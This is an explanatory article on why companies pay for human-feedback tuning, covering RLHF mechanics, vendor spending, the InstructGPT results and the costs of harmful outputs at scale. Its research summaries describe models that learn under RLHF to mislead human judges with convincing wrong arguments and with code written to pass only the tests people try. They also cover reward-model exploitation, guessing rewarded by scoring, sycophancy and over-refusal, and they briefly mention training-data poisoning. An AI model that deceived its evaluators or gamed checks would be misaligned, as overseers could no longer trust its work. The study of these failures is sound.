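# Commercial motives for tuning language models with human feedback

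## What human-feedback tuning is and what companies spend on it

Human-feedback tuning is the further training of a language model on example answers written by people, or on people's ratings or comparisons of the model's outputs. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF a key component in training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Human-feedback tuning is part of post-training, which is everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text. It is expensive because people have to read and judge the model's outputs.

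The usual business explanations for spending on human-feedback tuning are that it makes the product more reliable, prevents costly mistakes, wins the trust of business customers, keeps the company within the law and protects its reputation. Critics reply that the same market rewards flattery and funds too little safety work. Because both sides make claims about what the money buys, this section first explains how tuning works.

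### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained on text, much of it from the web, to assign a probability to each word or fragment of a word that might come next. The result, called a base model, contains a great deal of information but makes a poor product. If a user types "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?", the model may continue with another question, such as "Can I take it with alcohol?", because questions like this often appear in lists of frequently asked questions. They also appear in forum threads, where the next line may be a confident but wrong reply from a stranger. Both continuations are good predictions, but nobody would pay for them. A skilled user can get a proper answer from a base model by writing a prompt that looks like the start of a medical leaflet, but few customers will go to that trouble.

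Tuning usually starts with people writing good replies to a set of prompts. For example, a pharmacist might explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that treat it, and advise the person to check before taking it regularly. The company developing the model then trains the base model to predict replies like these, much as it earlier trained it to predict web text. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 began this way. The method gets the model to answer questions instead of continuing them. But good replies are slow to write, and each one shows the model a single acceptable answer without any information about the many bad ones.

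Comparing answers is easier for people than writing them. The model produces two answers and a rater picks the better one. Someone who could never write the pharmacist's note may still recognise which of two notes is clearer. The raters' accumulated choices are called preference data. Casper and colleagues trace the approach to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can learn what people want from what they choose.

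Reinforcement learning needs a score for far more answers than people could ever read, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would say. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The standard formula turns the gap between two answers' numbers into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

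Here r_A and r_B are the two scores and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater would choose A. If A scores 1 point higher, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the chance is 73%. A 2-point lead gives 88% and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, and it penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily when the score gap is larger.

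The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer the answer to others they might have seen, not that the answer is sure to be accurate or safe. The score also combines everything the raters cared about into a single number, from the tone of the reply to whether it includes a dangerous dose.

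In the final step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's training program makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This is the reinforcement learning in RLHF. The goal is a high average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from answers roughly like those the starting model writes. Its scores are unreliable on other kinds of text, and training hard for a high score pushes the language model towards text that the reward model scores too highly. The developer chooses how much weight to give the penalty. With too little weight, the model may produce text that scores well but reads badly, while too much means the tuning hardly changes anything.

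Developers repeat the cycle, collecting new judgements on the newer model's answers, which is one reason the cost recurs with each model.

### Who pays whom

Human-feedback tuning involves four parties besides the developer. A deployer builds another company's model into its own product or service, as a bank does when it adds a chat assistant to its app. The end user types the questions. A data vendor recruits, screens and pays raters, whose judgements the developer buys. The raters, usually contractors, do the writing, comparing or grading.

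The roles overlap a good deal. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the public without a separate deployer. A developer can also collect feedback from its own users for free, which Casper and colleagues regard as cutting corners because users' data may be biased or even deliberately sabotaged. A deployer can also take over part of the developer's job. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells data for post-training, told businesses in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that they can start from a capable open model and post-train it themselves "with a fraction of the resources required at the frontier".

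Users and deployers pay the developer, which pays the vendor, which pays the rater. Instructions follow the same route. The developer decides who may rate and what the guidelines say, and Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected evaluators for their agreement with its own researchers. About half of the evaluators in that project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. A reward model therefore learns what a particular group preferred under a particular company's instructions, which may differ from what the public wants. The guidelines are also an obvious place for a commercial motive to enter training, because a company that wants a more cautious or more agreeable product can write that into them.

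### What the spending adds up to

The best figures come from vendors. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published in July 2026, drew on financial documents that its reporters had seen. Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About $559 million of that (91%) came from model developers. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

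Gross revenue counts everything customers pay before the vendor pays its contractors, so it is a fair measure of what developers spend with Mercor but overstates Mercor's own earnings. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year.

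Mercor's annualized revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $2 billion in June. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimated that it had reached $3 billion by the end of October. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Annualized figures assume that monthly revenue will stay the same for a year, but a vendor with a few very large customers can lose one suddenly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by late July.

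Mercor is one of several vendors. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had reached nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million. According to the magazine feature *Feeding the machine*, Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at its older rival Scale AI. These figures cover different periods and measure different things, so they can't be added into an exact total, but based on them, American vendors receive several billion dollars a year.

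The evidence for the other widely repeated figure is much weaker. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the number from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk adds that the executives were estimating the size of a market.

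The figures available for named vendors are smaller. Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese labs accounted for about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue. Since Mercor earned $614 million over two quarters and was growing, that is somewhere between $6 million and $12 million. Another vendor, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Either most of the $500 million goes to firms whose Chinese sales nobody has estimated, or the $500 million estimate is too high.

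The trade does exist, although *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) described the two countries as relying largely on separate systems of data annotation. EconoTimes reports that by November 2026 the publication ChinaTalk had named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs, with evidence that varied by company. Mercor also plans an office in Asia, and Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company hopes to add Chinese developers to its clients there.

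Pay varies widely. Surge's rating platform paid around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters in October 2026 were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. The British platform Prolific offers lawyers up to $150. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarizes a Bloomberg report from a year earlier, which found Mercor advertising contract work at $20 to $185 an hour and Surge offering up to $1,000 to start-up chief executives and venture-capital partners. Many of these rates are the maximums in recruitment advertisements, and average pay is presumably well below them.

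According to that summary, Mercor was paying its professionals more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. If contractors receive two-thirds of revenue, customers were spending at a rate of about $820 million a year, close to Sacra's estimate of $760 million for the end of 2025.

### From quick comparisons to experts' tasks

Rates have risen because developers now hire experts, such as attorneys at $400 an hour, for work that takes more specialized knowledge than picking the friendlier of two replies. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that AI companies can no longer gather enough data by scraping the internet and now depend on firms that build specialized data for them. PYMNTS reports that experts already make up 30% of participants on Prolific.

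*Feeding the machine* calls preference data "a crude signal". A crowdworker's vote for answer A records that they liked it better, but not why. As models improve, the remaining errors are the ones that a hurried layperson is least likely to catch. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. In another, people overlooked security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. Payment per item gives raters a reason to hurry, and a confident tone can win votes for a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the mistakes that raters miss well, so those mistakes end up in the product.

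Developers have turned to experts to write grading criteria, often called rubrics. The expert lists in advance what a good answer must contain and what would ruin it, so a rubric records reasons that a vote alone leaves out. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might award two points for mentioning the effect on blood pressure and one for asking which tablets the person takes, and deduct five for any suggestion of stopping those tablets. Another model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, which means the feedback comes partly from humans and partly from AI.

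Experts also build simulated tasks, which the industry calls reinforcement-learning environments. The model does a job in a mock workplace and is scored on the result. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo describes vendors making fake copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel for these environments. Mercor's job advertisement *Civil Rights Attorney* offers $1,750 to $2,150 per task to a public-interest lawyer who will build a realistic set of working folders, with intake notes, case memos, pleadings and email threads.

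Mercor has published results for data of this type. According to EconoTimes, its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for post-training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. These figures are a vendor's account of its own product, but the gain is large for fewer than two thousand tasks and helps explain why developers will pay four-figure sums for a single task.

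Whether this still counts as human-feedback tuning depends on who does the scoring. It clearly counts if a lawyer grades the model's memo. If a program checks that a spreadsheet total is correct, a person designed the test but nobody judged the output. Some researchers reportedly expect environments to replace human feedback in certain settings, and in July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs them. Palazzolo suspects that the vendors' boom may soon pass. For now, their revenue figures combine comparisons, rubrics, environments and the testing of finished models.

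### Harm prevention and capability in the same invoice

The published figures do not separate spending on making models more capable from spending on preventing harm, so we cannot infer the developers' motives from them. The Information breaks down Mercor's revenue by type of customer, and the Forbes estimate covers data-labelling services as a whole.

Even an itemized invoice would not fully separate spending on usefulness from spending on safety, because the same work often improves both. A pharmacist who deducts five points for dangerous advice makes the model better at medical questions and less likely to injure someone, and there is no sensible way to divide the fee between the two. The same is true of a lawyer who marks down invented case law.

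Some purchases are clearly for either capability or harm prevention. Practice at filling in spreadsheets is capability work, while paying people to request instructions for a weapon, and then training the model to refuse, is harm prevention. Public descriptions of the trade mostly emphasize capability. Foody writes that labs want models that do "economically valuable work", and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes Mercor's contractors as translating professional judgment into AI capabilities. Some of the emphasis is salesmanship, because Foody is selling to businesses that want work done. But the jobs on offer fit the description, and capability probably accounts for most of the recent growth.

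Even if little of a vendor's revenue came from work on harmful outputs, that would not show that developers neglect harm. Much of this work can happen inside the developer's own company, where staff write policies and attack their own models, and vendor revenue doesn't include it. Spending also isn't proportional to influence on a model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues point to attacks that corrupted a model's training with very few planted examples. A small, cheap set of refusals could matter more to safety than a large order of office tasks. To separate safety motives from commercial ones, an outsider would need the developer's budget for each project and the guidelines it gave its raters.

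## The case that tuning makes a model good enough to sell

The simplest explanation for the spending is that an untuned model is a poor product. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* in January 2022. If a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's untuned model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, the tuned version, replied in one sentence that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. On this view, a company would pay for tuning even if no model had ever harmed anyone, because customers won't pay for a model that doesn't do what they ask.

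### The InstructGPT study

The founding evidence comes from OpenAI itself, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tuned GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI recruited through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork and screened partly on how well they spotted sensitive or harmful material. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. These customers had been trying out earlier tuned models on an experimental web page called the Playground. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal information. The contractors had to write prompts themselves for the first tuned models, because few customers gave plain instructions to a model that couldn't follow them.

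The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect preference data because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used its scores for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. They did this for models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

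The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the answers of the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In 85% of comparisons, they preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to GPT-3. Two contractors judging the same answers agreed only about 73% of the time, so the difference between the two models must usually have been easy to see.

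GPT-3 did better with a carefully written prompt, so two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the text that would best make it follow instructions. Even with the winning text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 lost 71% of comparisons. The researchers also hired raters who had produced none of the training data and had taken no screening test. These raters preferred the tuned models at about the same rate as the original contractors did, which is encouraging for a company that wants to sell the models to people who have never read its guidelines.

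Raters also recorded specific faults. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They more often followed explicit limits, such as a request for two paragraphs, and more of their answers were suitable for a customer assistant. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. A company building a product on the API would care about all of these results.

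The comparison with free data was the most useful one for a company deciding whether to pay raters at all. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Academic collections favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these were only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming were about 57%. Some tens of thousands of human answers and rankings on the kind of work customers were paying for improved the model more than a million free examples of other work.

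### Two per cent of the computing

The improvement took little computing. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Training the largest model on example answers took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60:

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 = 64.9 / 3,640 ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the new models, likewise reported that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. It suggested that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach through prompts, which would explain why so little training had such a large effect.

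Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give an even lower outside estimate of about 0.3%, based on the amount of text that passed through the model at each stage. OpenAI's figure is probably better, because their method treats reinforcement learning as needing no more computation per word than ordinary training, although the model also has to generate the answers.

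Both percentages cover only computing, and leave out the contractors' pay, the researchers' salaries and the failed runs. Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and experimental runs together cost "a fraction" of what GPT-3 did, but they give no amount. As a rough guess, if each of the 46,000 example answers and rankings took half an hour at $30 an hour, the labour would have cost $690,000. Mercor alone now takes in hundreds of times as much from developers every half-year, so the 1.8% is not a reliable guide to tuning as companies now practise it.

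Davidson and colleagues also estimated the benefit of tuning as a "compute-equivalent gain", C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute an untuned model would need to perform as well as the tuned one. Training on example answers pleased raters more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and RLHF then added the equivalent of more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying the two gives a gain of more than 3,900.

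Davidson and colleagues call this number overly optimistic because it was based on raters' approval, which the training had aimed for. The gain was still more than 130 on TruthfulQA and two tests of summarizing, but they found none on many other academic tests. Tuning was therefore very cost-effective for the work it targeted and of little use elsewhere.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on tuning existing models was, at the time, more cost-effective than training larger ones. They limited this claim to their customers' language tasks, and the evidence supports it there. But tuning and size were never really alternatives, and developers have kept paying for both. If tuning mostly draws out what a model has already learned, a company that stops building better base models will eventually have nothing left to draw out.

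The small model's win also suggests a saving that the study did not estimate. The computing needed per word grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a 1.3-billion-parameter model costs about a hundredth as much to run as GPT-3. A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time a customer sends a request. If tuning lets a smaller model satisfy the same customer, the savings can soon exceed the raters' wages.

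### What the customers were buying

Customers, like the raters, seem to have preferred InstructGPT. VentureBeat reported at the time that it handled about half of the API's traffic before OpenAI made it the default. Customers' choices are stronger evidence than ratings because they were choosing a model for their own work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective, the safer, more aligned models" were doing much better.

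The evidence has some weaknesses. Sutskever was promoting a product, and the traffic figure presumably came from OpenAI too. The figure also doesn't measure revenue, and half the traffic stayed with GPT-3, perhaps because some customers had already built their prompts around the older model. OpenAI also noted that the models it sold were trained slightly differently from those in the study, though with the same human feedback. Still, half the traffic is a good result for an optional product.

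Sutskever's pairing of "safer" with "more aligned" is harder to accept, because the tuned models were much better at following instructions but only a little safer. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to lead models into offensive language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote much more of it than GPT-3, because it followed that instruction better too.

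The tuned model showed no improvement on two tests of social bias, and it scored as more biased when asked to be respectful. OpenAI reported in a footnote to its announcement that the new models also did no better than the old ones on sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups or encouragement of abuse, although both rarely produced any of these in response to customers' prompts.

This was partly OpenAI's choice. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm when the two conflicted, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation. In the toxicity tests, the version trained on example answers alone was the least toxic, but raters also liked its answers least, possibly because many were very short or garbled. OpenAI relied on other measures for safety, such as reviewing customers' applications, filtering outputs and watching for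 misuse.

The early sales are good evidence that customers pay for a model that does as they ask, but weak evidence that they pay for a safe one. The researchers left the problem of refusing dangerous instructions for later, and when it was solved, customers began to complain about over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

### The alignment tax

Tuning also made the model worse at some tasks. After reinforcement learning, it scored below GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and one of translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, meaning the loss of capability, or the extra cost, of making a model behave as intended. The tax matters commercially because customers can switch to a more capable model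 that behaves worse. The researchers warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

The likely cause is that reinforcement learning rewards only what raters like on customers' prompts, so a model can lose skills that those prompts seldom use. The researchers' remedy was to mix some of GPT-3's original training text back in. In simplified form, the training then tries to maximize:

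reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (success at predicting the original text)

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty described in the previous section, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The third term is higher when the model still does well on its original training task, and γ sets the weight of that term.

With the third term, the drops in score shrank on every test, and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on a version of SQuAD and in translation. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. Raising β instead, to hold the model closer to its starting point, worked worse. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores.

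Tuning still made the model worse at some tasks, but mostly ones that few of OpenAI's customers used it for. Someone who wanted help with a story or a list of ideas got a better product, while someone who wanted French translated might have noticed slightly worse results. A developer can accept a loss like that, which helps explain why the method spread.

### Preferred answers and correct ones

This argument assumes that the answers people prefer are the ones that work. That is nearly true by definition for a slogan or a birthday poem, but when a question has a right answer, a preference is only evidence of quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often favour confident answers over hedged ones.

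Guidelines can also push the bias in the opposite direction. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged too much on easy questions. For example, its answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the result.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between approval and correctness. They asked people to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, while the model argued for one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Participants earned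 more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: general preference data | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements on this type of task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

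The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three settings. After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong choices and invented more convincing evidence for them. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a student was likely to try. In one example, its program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% and was laid out clearly enough for people to find the mistake. A company whose tuning had this result would have spent money making its product's errors harder to catch.

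The experiment has a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it was almost impossible for the model to succeed honestly on the reading task. The training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

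Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with a newer model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text mattered a great deal. They did not rerun the other two settings or the trials with people. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since human raters often can't check everything either.

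That defence is reasonable for a hurried crowdworker facing a long document, but it means the finding applies to fewer cases. The experiment shows that RLHF can teach a model to persuade when neither the model nor its scorer has the evidence, and the rerun shows that similar training improved accuracy when both had it. It is unknown how often commercial tuning resembles the first case. Developers can influence this by paying for raters' time, expertise and access to sources, which is a good commercial reason for the move to expensive experts. Feedback from ordinary users is more worrying because they aren't paid to check anything. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led real products to mislead people, a problem related to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

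### Paying models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a more recent OpenAI paper, attributes confident errors in large part to how developers score their models. It first shows that a base model will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The clearest case is facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

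Post-training could solve much of this by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and related methods with reducing some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so to maximize its score it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

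They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. A guess that has probability p of being right then scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. The pharmacist's rubric in the previous section works similarly.

The choice of score can change which product looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter article on the same research, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model has the higher accuracy score, but of the questions each model attempted, the newer one got about 46% right and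 the older one about 24%. A customer who acts on the answers should want the newer model, but would choose the older one if they compared only accuracy scores.

Reinforcement learning may also make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse afterwards. This is also an alignment tax, and for a business that sells advice it is more troubling than a few lost points in translation.

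### What preferences add to automatic checking

Developers now do much of their post-training on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. These checks reward correctness, so when the tests are thorough, they avoid rewarding persuasive errors. If most of a model's reliability now comes from this training, the 2022 results overstate how much human preferences contribute to it today.

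The clearest public account of such training concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover it, describes a first version that learned only from rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. It reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the main reasoning stage because the model might have found ways to exploit them. For the final version, it added them in the last stage to reward helpfulness and safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this step is meant to polish the model, and reports that Alibaba and Xiaomi trained models in similar ways.

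Stage-by-stage results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give an idea of how much the final stage of tuning improved the model. Training on reasoning tasks hardly changed its results on tests of what users prefer. The final stage added little in maths and code, where the score on one set of maths problems rose from 95.4% to 97.3%, but it raised results on two tests of user preference, AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, by 25% and 17%.

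Preference rewards can't explain the whole gain, because the last stage also included more reasoning practice. The comparison is also circular in the same way Davidson and colleagues noticed with InstructGPT, because a model trained to produce preferred answers will do well on a test that measures preference. The preferences behind a reward model may be AI feedback, in which case no rater was paid for them. The recipe is almost two years old, and the leading American companies publish less about theirs, so the balance may have shifted again.

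The value of tuning with human feedback depends on what a company sells. A developer of coding tools can check much of its product automatically, although it still needs people to write good tasks and tests. Open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up more than half of OpenAI's 2022 sample, have no correct answers to check against, so the developer has to find out what people think of the result.

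## The case that harmful outputs cost too much at scale

A model can please most of its users and still lose money for the company behind it, if the few answers that go badly wrong are expensive enough. On the loss-avoidance view, companies pay for human-feedback tuning because it costs less than the lawsuits, refunds and emergency repairs that they would otherwise face. The view rests on a simple formula:

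expected cost = N × p × c

Here N is the number of times people use the model, p is the share of uses that produce a harmful output, and c is the average cost to the company of one such output. This cost excludes harm that the company never pays for, however serious.

Suppose a developer's model handles a billion requests a month, one request in a million ends in a harmful output, and each harmful output costs the developer $500 on average. The expected cost of those 1,000 outputs is $500,000 a month. Retraining that halves the failure rate saves $250,000 a month, so a $2 million retraining project pays for itself in eight months. A deployer with a million requests a month and the same failure rate would save only $250 a month, too little to justify the project. Retraining costs about the same however many people use the model, but the savings grow with use, so the argument is strongest for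 the biggest companies.

### Small rates and large numbers

A one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output is safe for a single conversation, but at least one failure becomes almost certain as use grows. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, this comes to 63% after a million uses and more than 99.99% after ten million. A company handling a billion requests a month should expect about 33 failures a day. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem in advance, because a tester who tries 10,000 typical requests has only a 1% chance of seeing such a failure. This is one reason developers write tests full of unusually difficult requests.

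A model's failures are also more likely to repeat across customers than a human workforce's mistakes. If one call-centre employee misreads the refund policy, the company owes refunds to that employee's callers, and other employees will mostly make other mistakes. A chatbot's users all talk to copies of the same model, so a tendency to misstate the policy, or to agree with a user's delusion, appears in every conversation that triggers it. The average cost may be no higher than with human staff, but the claims arrive together, from people with the same complaint who can share lawyers and evidence. However, a single repair to the model also reaches all of its users.

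The average in the formula can hide rare, expensive failures. Imagine a million harmful outputs, of which 999,990 cost a dollar each in complaint handling and ten contribute to deaths and cost $10 million each in litigation. The total is about $101 million, and the ten cases account for 99% of it. Someone who examined a random thousand outputs would almost certainly see only one-dollar failures and would estimate the total at $1 million. A company that wants to limit its losses therefore can't just train against the failures users complain about most. It also has to pay people, including doctors for some cases, to find and correct failures that hardly ever happen.

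### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The most detailed public numbers are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of severe mental distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week, and how much a retrained GPT-5 improved on earlier models. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*).

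| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People a week, at 800 million users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in substandard responses in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
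| Acceptable responses on a hard automated test, before and after | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The three groups overlap, so adding their counts would include some people twice. The counts are also rough, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it wrongly flags about 10,000 people. A small change in how OpenAI defines or detects a sign could change the figures considerably.

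The first two rows measure how often people for whom a bad answer could be disastrous use ChatGPT, and many of them may have received a good one. To estimate the expected cost, we also need the rate of bad answers and the cost of each, and OpenAI has published neither. If, purely for illustration, 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received a harmful response in a given week before the retraining, that would be 12,000 people. A 65% reduction would leave 4,200, which is 7,800 fewer a week, or about 406,000 fewer a year. If one in 100,000 of those responses would have led to a claim costing $10 million, the average cost would be $100 per response, and the retraining would save about $41 million a year. If the rate of harmful responses was 0.1% instead, it would save about $4 million. These estimates include only what the company might pay, which has little to do with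 the value of a life.

### What the clinicians did

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them worked on the research behind the update. Some wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, and others rated the safety of different models' responses. InstructGPT's contractors had given feedback in much the same ways. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations and used them in training. In one of its examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained model takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can do this, then suggests ways to calm down and people to call. OpenAI put this model into ChatGPT on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

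OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it paid the clinicians. If 170 of them each worked 100 hours at $200 an hour, the total cost was $3.4 million. The savings in the example above would easily cover that at a 1% failure rate, but would barely cover it at 0.1%.

To check the result, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. They agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors had agreed in 2022, so experts evidently still disagree about how to answer questions this hard.

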